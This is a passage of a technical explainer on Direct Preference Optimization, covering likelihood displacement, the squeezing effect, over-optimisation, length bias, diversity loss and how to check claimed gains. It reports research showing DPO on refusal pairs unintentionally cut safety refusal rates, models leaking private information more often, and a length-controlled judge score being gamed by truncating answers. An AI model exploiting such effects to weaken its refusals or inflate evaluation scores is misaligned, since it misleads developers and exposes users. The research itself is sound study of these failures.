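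The team then found the catastrophic kind in safety training. They took instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B, both of which already refused most unsafe requests, and sampled two responses from each model to every unsafe request in the SORRY-Bench dataset. They always labelled a refusal as preferred over a compliant answer. When both responses refused or both complied, they used a reward model to choose the preferred one. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another.

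After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. No pair in the data ranked compliance above refusal. Training on only the pairs with two refusals also lowered refusal rates, as did training on only the pairs with two compliant answers.

### Learning dynamics and the squeezing effect

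Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, approached the same problem by asking how one training update changes a model's predictions on everything else. They call this subject learning dynamics. To a first approximation, the change in another response's log-probability depends on three things:

- how far the model's prediction is from the training target, which sets the strength and direction of the update
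- how similar the network treats the two examples as being, which sets how much of the update carries over
- the model's current probabilities, which must still add up to 1 afterwards

When a small image classifier is trained on a handwritten 4, the probability it assigns to "4" also rises for images of a 9, because the network represents the two digits similarly. In the same way, SFT on one response also raises the probability of similar responses at first, but their probabilities later fall because all probabilities must add up to 1.

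DPO adds a downward push on the rejected response. A four-token example shows its side effects. Each row below starts from the same probabilities and takes one gradient step of size 1 on the token scores:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| After pushing down D | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| After pushing down B | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.007 |

Pushing down token D lowers its probability by less than 0.01 but raises A's by 0.09. Most of A's gain comes from B and C, which the update did not target. The gradient raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token's lead over the others grows. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the rejected token was already unlikely, so C loses more probability from pushing down D than from pushing down B.

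To look for the effect in language models, they trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs and tracked many responses that were not in the data, including paraphrases of both members of each pair. During DPO, the log-probability of every type of response they tracked fell, except for a sequence made by taking the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. That sequence's log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses by less, from −130 to −90.

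The model's most probable continuation isn't necessarily a good one. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO runs. They also found that a longer SFT stage made the later fall worse, which their account predicts because SFT concentrates probability on fewer responses. Ren's *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same analysis to GRPO, which also lowers the probability of some responses, so replacing DPO with reinforcement learning doesn't remove the underlying mechanism.

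The two accounts conflict on where rejected responses should come from. Ren and Sutherland's account favours sampling them from the policy, because such responses are more likely and lowering their probability causes less squeezing. But two responses from the same model tend to be similar, which Razin and colleagues identify as the cause of displacement. In Cai and colleagues' code experiments, low-probability rejected programs worked better than high-probability ones. This suggests that similarity was the greater problem there, but their models trained on verified programs, so the result may not carry over to chat.

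### When the fall is harmless

The chosen log-probability should fall somewhat even in a perfect run. If developers first run SFT on the chosen responses, those responses become roughly typical of what the reference model writes. The average log ratio over the reference model's own responses equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start and becomes negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model.

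The three-response example used to derive the loss has this property. Its best policy has log ratios of −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33, which average −0.23 when weighted by the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The argument applies only on average, and only when the chosen responses resemble the reference model's output. If a stronger model wrote them, training could raise their probability.

Rafailov and colleagues found that as summarisation models became less likely to produce the chosen responses, their win rates first improved and then declined, so a large fall in likelihood was a warning sign. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, also saw improvement during a fall: chat scores rose while the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training with a modified DPO loss.

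For general chat, a falling curve is a reason to read some samples, but it doesn't justify stopping the run by itself. Training that targets one narrow behaviour, such as refusing unsafe requests, needs direct tests of that behaviour throughout the run.

### Preventing harmful displacement

**Filtering similar pairs.** Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure from their analysis, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions of a response. Then

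CHES = S(chosen) · S(rejected) − S(chosen) · S(chosen)

A higher score predicts more displacement, and computing it takes one pass over the dataset and no training. The team sorted UltraFeedback pairs by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. Chosen log-probabilities fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups.

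In the refusal experiment, the team kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when the team kept more. Few developers would want to discard 85% of a general preference set, so this filter suits narrow datasets better. A quicker first check is to count how many pairs contain two refusals, or two answers that differ only in wording.

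The refusal filter divides by length because the raw score tends to be low when the chosen response is the longer one. Filtering on the raw score could therefore leave a dataset that favours long answers.

**Protecting the chosen response.** DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty inside the loss whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

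−log σ(margin − β × λ × max(0, log[π_ref(chosen | x) / π(chosen | x)]))

In the example pair, the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 5. With λ = 5, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 × 5 = 2.5, which turns the margin of 0.7 into −1.8 and raises the loss from 0.40 to 1.95. If the log-probabilities were −50 and −55 instead, the margin would still be 0.7 but the penalty would be zero. The policy therefore has to widen the margin without making the chosen response less likely. The penalty applies only to that response, so other good answers to the prompt can still lose probability.

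Pal and colleagues blamed displacement on pairs with a small edit distance, where the two responses differ by only a few tokens. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement on UltraFeedback. But the two responses in an UltraFeedback pair usually come from different models and rarely differ so little, so this result is weaker evidence about mathematics solutions that are identical except for one wrong digit.

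A related remedy adds an ordinary SFT term on the chosen response to the loss. This prevented the drop in refusals in the refusal experiment, but filtering raised the refusal rate further. Razin and colleagues did not include DPO-Positive in that comparison.

Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely, so DPO no longer pushes down responses that are already improbable. Before DPO, judges preferred the new model to the ordinary SFT model in 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, the new pipeline won 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. After six epochs, those figures fell to 67% and 54%. The models were small and trained for longer than the usual single epoch, so squeezing was probably worse than in most current runs.

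**Weakening the downward push.** *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, a 2025 study of models that process both images and text, blames squeezing on easy rejected responses, whose gradient can stay disproportionately large even when the loss is small.<br>

If the account in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* is right, regulating that gradient should be enough to fix the problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) proposes using prior knowledge to weaken the downward push on the rejected response. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser instead. It attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where a downward push makes errors grow fastest. It uses an existing method to discourage movement into such regions.

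Removing DPO's downward push on rejected responses altogether would probably be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates this push from the upward one and finds that, later in training, the downward push shapes responses to unfamiliar prompts. This may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when further training improves the training objective but makes the model's output worse. RLHF is prone to it because its reward model is imperfect, and Rafailov and colleagues found much the same pattern in DPO.

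"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" reports experiments on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts. Each model size was trained with DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC, at seven values of β. A lower β allows a larger KL divergence from the reference model. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rates rose to a peak and then declined.

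With loose KL constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first 25% of an epoch and then got worse as the KL divergence kept rising. The usual precaution of training for only one epoch would not have prevented this decline.

The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest for a given β and began to over-optimise almost immediately. Models trained with IPO generally drifted less than those trained with DPO, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. This supports the theoretical case for IPO's bounded margin, at least for summarisation.

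A formula from earlier work on RLHF described the curves well:

win rate ≈ d × (a − b × log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b are fitted to the data. At small d the first term dominates and quality rises, while at large d the logarithmic term makes it fall. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the data support a peak but don't determine its exact shape.

Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that preference pairs don't fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains one label preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. The policy could split all its probability between A and B, or it could give nearly all of it to C, which no annotator saw, and divide the rest equally between A and B. Real datasets cover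 a tiny fraction of possible responses, so many policies fit them equally well. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

The paper reports similar trends for Gemma 2 2B and for Anthropic's dialogue data. There seems to be no newer replication on larger models. They may tolerate more training, since the 6.9-billion-parameter models did. Until someone tests this, it is safest to save several checkpoints within the first epoch and compare their outputs.

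### Growing length

Excess length is the easiest form of over-optimisation to spot. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, where chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, but the trained model's answers were far longer than either. With β = 0.1, they were almost twice as long as the SFT model's after 10% of an epoch. The win rate peaked at that point, and further training increased only the length and the KL divergence.

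The problem comes from how the implicit reward scores the policy's new responses. Length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variation on those responses, but had little or no correlation with it on the dataset's own responses. A check that uses only the dataset's pairs would therefore miss the bias.

Park and colleagues' remedy subtracts α points of reward for every token. Following the same derivation as ordinary DPO gives the loss

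−log σ(margin + α × (|chosen| − |rejected|))

The extra term has a plus sign because, when the chosen response is longer, the term accounts for part of the preference and leaves the policy less to learn from the pair. In the Moon example, the chosen response, A, has 180 tokens and D has 60. With α = 0.01, the extra term is 1.2, which lowers the pair's starting weight from 0.5 to 0.23. If D were chosen instead, the weight would rise to 0.77.

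After two epochs on the dialogue data, the length-regularised model had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with answers little more than half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Among models with similar answer lengths, regularisation improved win rates by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summarisation. Without matching for length, the differences were small and not statistically significant. GPT-4 judged the answers, and its known bias towards longer answers would have put the shorter ones at a disadvantage.

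Controlling length doesn't always prevent over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues tried the same loss on summarisation, win rates still peaked and then declined, and the decline may have been worse. They also found that smaller models and tighter KL budgets made the implicit reward depend more on length, perhaps because a model with little room to change learns the simplest pattern first. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the problem comes partly from the DPO objective's own sensitivity to length, and modifies the likelihoods to reduce it.

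Repeated rounds of DPO can make answers grow even longer. Shen and colleagues found that building new pairs from the latest model's responses in each round improved chat scores but lengthened answers. Even in a single round with Mistral 7B, switching from UltraFeedback's responses to the model's own increased the average answer length from 1,623 to 2,198 characters.

They suspect that similarity between the responses is partly to blame. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two responses in a self-generated pair had an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for UltraFeedback pairs. Such pairs are hard for a reward model to rank, yet DPO still tries to separate them. Their modified loss replaces the margin with

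β × [policy gap − (1 + c) × reference gap]

Each gap is the chosen log-probability minus the rejected one, and c is a positive constant. The policy's gap must be larger than DPO requires if the reference model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, and can be smaller if the reference model gives it a lower probability. Longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities, so the change also gives more weight to pairs in which the chosen response is shorter.

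In iterative training, this loss performed as well as other methods while producing much shorter answers, and adding an SFT term improved it further. SimPO produced the longest answers despite its length normalisation. But the full method, AIPO, didn't always produce shorter answers than other published models. Its Llama 3 8B model averaged 1,977 characters against 2,066 for the rival method SPPO, but its Mistral 7B model averaged 2,423 against 2,163.

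### Loss of variety

A model can also improve its average answer by giving nearly the same answer every time. This loss of variety matters for creative writing, contested questions, and methods that sample many solutions and pick the most common result. The squeezing effect can cause it, and so can a low β, which concentrates the ideal policy on the highest-reward response.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to find out which stage causes the loss of diversity. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Think models write a reasoning trace before answering, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero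 models skip SFT and DPO.

| Models | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little diversity left before DPO. Think's SFT data came from two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. On a few mathematics and code tasks, DPO increased diversity slightly. The comparison doesn't isolate DPO's effect, since the two lines also used different preference pairs and Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT model. Still, it suggests measuring diversity both before and after DPO, to avoid attributing an earlier stage's losses to DPO.

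On a story-writing task, the Think model's diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, even as its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Counting distinct words would not have revealed this loss, and neither would win rates, because both final models still beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons on that task.

Some of the lost diversity was only a loss of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct responses alone, 83% of the decline remained on IFEval, so the models had narrowed their range of good answers. Only 38% remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems. Telling the Think models to skip their reasoning traces lowered accuracy on hard tasks but did little to restore diversity, which suggests that the problem should be fixed in the training data.

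### Symptoms, checks and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First loss is not 0.69 | Reference differs from the starting policy, or dropout is on | Compare the two models' log-probabilities before training | Load the intended checkpoint; switch dropout off |
| Loss stays near 0.69 | Learning rate too low, or β too small for the loss | KL divergence; whether the code divides by length | If KL is flat, raise the learning rate; if KL is rising, correct β |
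| Chosen log-probability falls slowly while samples improve | Normal movement away from the reference model | Held-out scores and a sample of outputs | None needed |
| Refusals or another target behaviour decline | Pairs whose two responses are too similar | Share of pairs with two responses of the same kind; length-normalised CHES score | Filter those pairs; add clearer contrasts; try DPO-Positive or an SFT term |
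| Repeated phrases | Squeezing towards the model's most likely tokens | Log-probability of the most likely continuation | Stop earlier; shorten SFT; try SFT on both responses |
| Win rate declines while margins grow | Over-optimisation | KL divergence and win rate at several checkpoints per epoch | Use an earlier checkpoint; raise β; try IPO |
| Answers keep getting longer | Length bias that grows outside the training pairs | Generated lengths against dataset lengths; win rate at matched length | Balance lengths in the pairs; use a length-regularised loss |
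| Samples for one prompt all make the same points | Narrow SFT data, or DPO concentrating probability | Diversity of meaning among correct answers, before and after DPO | Broaden the SFT data; use an earlier DPO checkpoint or a higher β |

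## Checking claims of better output quality

The first evidence that DPO improves a model's writing came from the paper that introduced it. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, summaries and dialogue, using models of at most 6 billion parameters, which are now long out of date. They used a language model to judge the summaries and dialogue, and later work on chat models has largely kept this method.

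### The original experiments

In the film-review task, GPT-2 Large had to continue the opening words of a review so that the review was positive. A sentiment classifier labelled the training pairs, and its score also served as the true reward, so the team could directly measure how each method traded reward against KL divergence from the reference model. They made 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and simpler methods, allowing some to move further from the reference model than others, and recorded reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with PPO runs that used the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model.

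That last result is evidence about the PPO runs as much as about DPO. Both methods have the same objective and the same best policy, so PPO with the true reward should have been able to get close to that policy. It probably fell short because it was poorly optimised, which more tuning might have improved.

For summaries, the team trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Reddit posts. They measured its win rate, here the share of posts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one written by a person. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token. At higher temperatures, which make sampling more random, PPO's win rate could drop to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. For a developer who wants varied answers, that smaller drop may matter more than the 4-point gap.

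The team then tested both models on news articles, a kind of text that had not been in their preference training. DPO still did better than PPO, winning 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries to PPO's 26%, but both models lost most of the time.

The dialogue test compared replies from Pythia 2.8B with the preferred replies in Anthropic's dataset. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred replies. It did about as well as sampling 128 answers from the SFT model and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, which is far too slow for everyday use.

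The dialogue test had no proper PPO baseline. The researchers tried a public PPO model trained by other developers, but found no prompt or temperature that made it beat the base Pythia 2.8B model. They used the best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in for PPO, so the result can't show that DPO beats a well-run PPO. Later experiments compared the two more carefully.

The dataset's preferred replies were also a low bar. One of them answers "what is 7 plus 2" with "11".

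### GPT-4 and the human judges

Because most of these results depended on GPT-4's judgment, the team checked it against people. They recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students with technical backgrounds, and left out one who finished late. Each volunteer compared 25 pairs of summaries. One summary in every pair came from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting, and the other came from one of three competitors:

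| | DPO | SFT model | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, human judges (%) | 58 | 43 | 17 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt (%) | 47 | 27 | 13 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt (%) | 54 | 32 | 12 |
| Agreement between two people (%) | 65 | – | 87 |
| Agreement between GPT-4 (concise prompt) and people (%) | 67 | 79 | 85 |

The 58% for DPO has a margin of error of at least 6 points, and probably somewhat more, because two volunteers judged most of the pairs and their answers were not independent. People seem to have preferred DPO's summaries, but perhaps only slightly.

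The volunteers often disagreed about which summary was better. They agreed on 65% of pairs, compared with the 51% expected if two judges each picked DPO at random 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers about as often as they agreed with each other. This makes it a reasonable substitute for one volunteer, although that standard is easy to meet when the comparison is this close.

The judge's prompt affected win rates more than the choice of algorithm did. Under the simple prompt, the judge had to pick the summary that better covered the post's important points. The concise prompt added that a good summary leaves out unimportant details and is "both precise and concise". This addition raised DPO's win rate against PPO from 47% to 54%, a larger change than the 4-point gap between the two methods' win rates against human-written summaries.

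Rafailov and colleagues chose the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to those of the volunteers. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 had favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The choice was sensible, though they based it partly on the comparison they wanted to settle. With the concise prompt, GPT-4 still gave the SFT model a win rate of 32%, where people gave it 43%. It ranked the three competitors in the same order as people did but exaggerated PPO's lead over SFT.

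A judge can also be plainly wrong. On the "7 plus 2" question, the DPO model answered nine, then added rambling text about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4, the judge, chose the dataset's answer of "11" and called it accurate.

### Zephyr and AlpacaEval

Five months after the DPO paper, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues applied the method to a general chat model in *Zephyr* (2023). They started from Mistral 7B and ran SFT on about 200,000 conversations, then DPO on UltraFeedback. Training took a few hours on 16 GPUs and required no new human labels.

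Two benchmarks measured chat quality. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and GPT-4 compared each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then more SFT on UltraFeedback's best responses | 6.19 | 78.5 |
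| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |
| SFT, then three epochs of DPO (final Zephyr) | 7.34 | 90.6 |

The paper describes a "large increase in both benchmarks" from adding DPO. On AlpacaEval, one epoch added only 0.4 points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so this is not a clear gain. The final model's 5-point lead over SFT is about three standard errors and harder to attribute to chance. The third row may be a more useful comparison, because SFT on the best responses made the model worse, while DPO, which also used the rejected ones, did not.

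A larger problem is that GPT-4 had also rated the responses in UltraFeedback. DPO could therefore raise the score by training the model to match GPT-4's preferences, whether or not people share them. Tunstall and colleagues call this their study's main limitation, and Lambert notes that GPT-4 is known to favour outputs that resemble its own. Zephyr scored slightly above GPT-3.5 Turbo on AlpacaEval (90.6% to 89.4%) but clearly below it on MT-Bench (7.34 to 7.94), and the team found it much weaker than proprietary models at mathematics and coding.

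MT-Bench barely distinguishes one method from another. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained Mistral 7B Instruct with nine preference losses and got MT-Bench scores between 6.2 and 6.6. On AlpacaEval 2, a harder version with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent, the same models had length-corrected win rates from 20.3% to 32.1%.

### Correcting for length

That correction comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They showed how much length mattered by comparing GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers with those it gave when told to be detailed or concise. Its answers won 64.3% of comparisons when it was told to give as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% when it was told to be concise. A training method that makes answers longer, as DPO often does, can benefit from the same preference for length.

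Their remedy is a logistic regression fitted to the judge's decisions:

P(win) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term captures how good the model's answers are relative to the opponent's. The instruction term allows for some prompts being harder than others. The length term is

φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences)

where φ measures how strongly length sways the judge for that model. The tanh function levels off at 1, so extra length matters less once an answer is already much longer than its opponent's. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would have won if both answers had been equally long.

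Suppose an SFT model writes answers as long as the opponent's and has a model term of −0.85. Its win rate is σ(−0.85) = 30%, with or without the correction. DPO then improves the model term to −0.75 and makes the answers longer by one standard deviation. With φ = 0.5, the length term is 0.5 × tanh(1) = 0.38. Leaving out the instruction term for simplicity:

- The raw win rate is σ(−0.75 + 0.38) = σ(−0.37) = 41%, a gain of 11 points.
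- The length-controlled win rate is σ(−0.75) = 32%, a gain of 2 points.

Most of the apparent improvement came from length. Published results show the same pattern to varying degrees:

| Comparison on AlpacaEval 2 | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, before and after DPO | 14.7 → 24.9 | 17.1 → 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, before and after CPO | 14.7 → 28.8 | 17.1 → 23.8 |
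| Llama 3 8B, DPO and DPO with Penalization | 39.5 → 47.6 | 41.8 → 46.4 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) and a DPO-trained Mistral model | 15.8 → 34.9 | 30.2 → 30.0 |

The first two rows come from Meng and colleagues. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) drops DPO's reference model and adds an SFT term. It beat DPO by 4 points on raw win rate but trailed it by 3 on length-controlled win rate. Controlling for length cut CPO's gain over the starting model from 14.1 points to 6.7 but hardly changed DPO's.

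The third row is from Sun, whose penalty lengthened the average answer from 1,909 to 2,057. The gain over DPO fell from 8.1 points to 4.5. In the same paper's Gemma 2 9B runs, DPO beat SimPO by 4 points on raw win rate but lost by 6 after the correction.

The last row compares two entries on the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, a Mistral model and GPT-4. The Mistral entry used the best of 16 sampled answers to each prompt, and the selected answers were more than twice as long as GPT-4's. Its 19-point lead over GPT-4 disappeared once length was controlled for.

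The corrected scores also match human preferences better. Across 38 models, their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement was not quite statistically significant.

Length control corrects only for a judge's preference for longer answers. The judge may still favour lists or answers that sound like its own, and the formula doesn't check facts. If a longer answer wins because it contains something useful, the correction may remove some of that credit. The score can also be manipulated. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only the strong ones intact, an early version of the formula raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A safeguard in the final version reduced this to 12.2%.

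Another way to check a claim is to repeat the comparisons with a different judge. Mistral Large won 32.7% of comparisons when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was, and 45.5% when it judged itself. All three judges ranked the five models tested in the same order, so a ranking may be safer to trust than the size of a lead.

### Knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics

A model can score better on chat while getting worse at other tasks. Many papers therefore also report MMLU, which tests knowledge with multiple-choice exam questions, and TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite answers based on common misconceptions. They often include GSM8K too.

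The broadest of these comparisons is by Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into Alignment*. They presented it at a workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in 2025, although a first version dates from April 2024. They trained Mistral 7B with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO and tested the models on 13 benchmarks. The table sets their DPO results beside those of Meng and colleagues:

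| Comparison | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT, Saeidi and colleagues | 60.9 → 59.9 | 43.7 → 44.8 | 26.8 → 30.6 |
| Mistral 7B after SFT, Meng and colleagues | 60.1 → 58.5 | 40.4 → 53.1 | 28.1 → 21.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Saeidi and colleagues | 61.0 → 61.6 | 49.5 → 68.2 | 37.7 → 33.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Meng and colleagues | 60.4 → 60.5 | 66.8 → 66.7 | 40.5 → 40.3 |
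| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meng and colleagues | 67.1 → 66.9 | 51.7 → 59.0 | 68.7 → 49.8 |

Knowledge hardly moved in any row. That is what one would expect from a short run on chat preferences, which contain few new facts.

Saeidi and colleagues conclude that preference training on an instruction-tuned model improves truthfulness, and the third row shows a gain of nearly 19 points. But their "before" model was a version of Mistral 7B Instruct that had been through another round of SFT, while DPO started from the original. Meng and colleagues tested the original and measured 66.8, only 1.4 points below the DPO model's 68.2. Unless the two teams' test code differs in some important way, most of the gain appears because the extra SFT lowered the "before" model's truthfulness.

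DPO raised TruthfulQA scores in some other runs, by 7 points for Llama 3 and nearly 13 for one Mistral model. Meng and colleagues suspect the preference data contain examples that emphasise truthfulness. UltraFeedback's ratings do include truthfulness and honesty.

With different data the result can reverse. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, using SFT followed by either PPO or DPO. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average, mostly during SFT. Other behaviour changed as well:

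- The models became better at recognising immoral actions. They missed 56.8% of them before training and 40.3% after DPO.
- They agreed with stereotyped statements more than 80% of the time, up from less than 40%. Most of this change also came from SFT.
- They more often revealed personal information that a user had asked them to keep private. This increase came mainly from the PPO or DPO stage, perhaps because preferences for helpful answers teach a model to comply.

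The clearest losses appear in mathematics. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 19 points on GSM8K after DPO, while its length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 26.0 to 40.3. Meng and colleagues list the choice of data, the training settings and a mismatch in chat format during testing as possible causes. Li's 2026 experiments, described earlier, showed that formatting alone can move GSM8K scores by tens of points, so part of the drop may not reflect weaker mathematical ability.

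The two teams report changes in opposite directions for Mistral 7B after SFT, despite using the same base model, SFT conversations and preference dataset. However, Saeidi and colleagues used a batch size of 8 and Meng and colleagues used 128, so Saeidi's team made about 16 times as many updates per epoch. DPO on Tülu 3's broader set of pairs raised GSM8K scores in Geng and colleagues' experiments, so a decline is not inevitable.

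The workshop study also reports limited gains in reasoning, but it gives the wrong average score for DPO after SFT. It reports 65.64 across seven reasoning tests, slightly below the SFT model's 66.09. The seven scores average 68.29, so DPO gained 2.2 points, mostly from a single test of whether statements about sports are plausible. The study's claim that CPO outscored GPT-4 in the science and technology category of MT-Bench also needs care, because that category has only 20 questions.

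Readers can learn little from an evaluation when the training run has gone wrong, as a small study shows. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning*, Yu, Qiu and Fu (2026) trained a version of Mistral 7B on 11,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested it on 100 knowledge questions. Word overlap with the reference answers fell from 0.30 to 0.23, and the team found no significant improvement when they read the answers. But the training loss was 4.95 when they first logged it and later spiked to 33.7, whereas an unchanged copy of the reference model would have had a loss of 0.69.

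The human check by Yu and colleagues was also loose. One question was which government department the British weather service joined in 2011. The DPO model named a department, while the original model described the service's history and named none. They rated both answers accurate and recorded no improvement.

### A checklist for a reported gain

1. **Same data and starting model.** Both methods should start from the same checkpoint and use the same preference data. The paper should also give scores for that checkpoint before any further training, or a loss from extra SFT can pass for a gain from DPO.
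2. **A tuned baseline.** Meng and colleagues tried four learning rates for every method, along with the method's own settings. After that effort, many DPO variants showed no advantage over plain DPO.
3. **A judge unlike the labeller.** If GPT-4 labelled the pairs, a model from another family should judge the answers. The ranking should also survive a reasonable change to the judge's prompt.
4. **Length.** The paper should report average answer length and both the raw and length-controlled win rates. If only the raw rate rises, the model may simply be writing more.
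5. **A human check of adequate size.** When two methods are close, 400 independent judgments give a margin of error of about 5 points, and a margin of 2 points takes about 2,400. The judges should not know which model wrote which answer.
6. **Other abilities.** Knowledge, truthfulness, mathematics and refusals all need retesting, with the chat format the model was trained to use. An average across benchmarks is not enough. Llama 3's average over six tests fell by only 1 point in the run that cost it 19 on GSM8K.

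## Pairing whole solutions to improve reasoning

In the early experiments, DPO on general chat preferences did little for mathematics and sometimes made models worse at it. Problems with known answers allow another kind of preference pair, because a program can check a solution's final answer and nobody has to judge how well it reads. The basic recipe is a loop:

1. The model writes many solutions to each training problem.
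2. A program checks each final answer, as in RLVR.
3. The developer pairs correct solutions, as chosen, with wrong ones, as rejected.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs.
5. The updated model writes new solutions, and the loop repeats.

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. A solution that computes 48 / 2 = 24 and then 48 + 24 = 72 is correct. One that doubles instead of halving gets 48 + 96 = 144. Because the same model wrote both solutions, they probably differ little in style, which makes them a natural pair. A problem that the model always solves or never solves yields no pairs.

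Each round uses a fixed set of pairs, as ordinary DPO does, but the next round's pairs come from the updated model. The method therefore falls between offline and online training.

### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

Similar loops had already raised chat scores, but with only modest gains in reasoning. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) then reported a large improvement in mathematics. The team started from Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model now long out of date, and used only the 7,500 or so training problems in GSM8K. In each round the model wrote 30 solutions per problem. They added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct ones, so that problems the model never solved could still supply pairs.

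They formed ten pairs per problem by going down the lists of correct and wrong solutions in parallel, returning to the top of a list whenever it ran out. With 26 correct and 4 wrong solutions, for example, the ten pairs contain ten different correct solutions and use each wrong one two or three times. After filtering, each round had 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

The loss adds a second term to DPO's:

−log σ(margin) + α × [−log π(chosen | x) / |chosen|]

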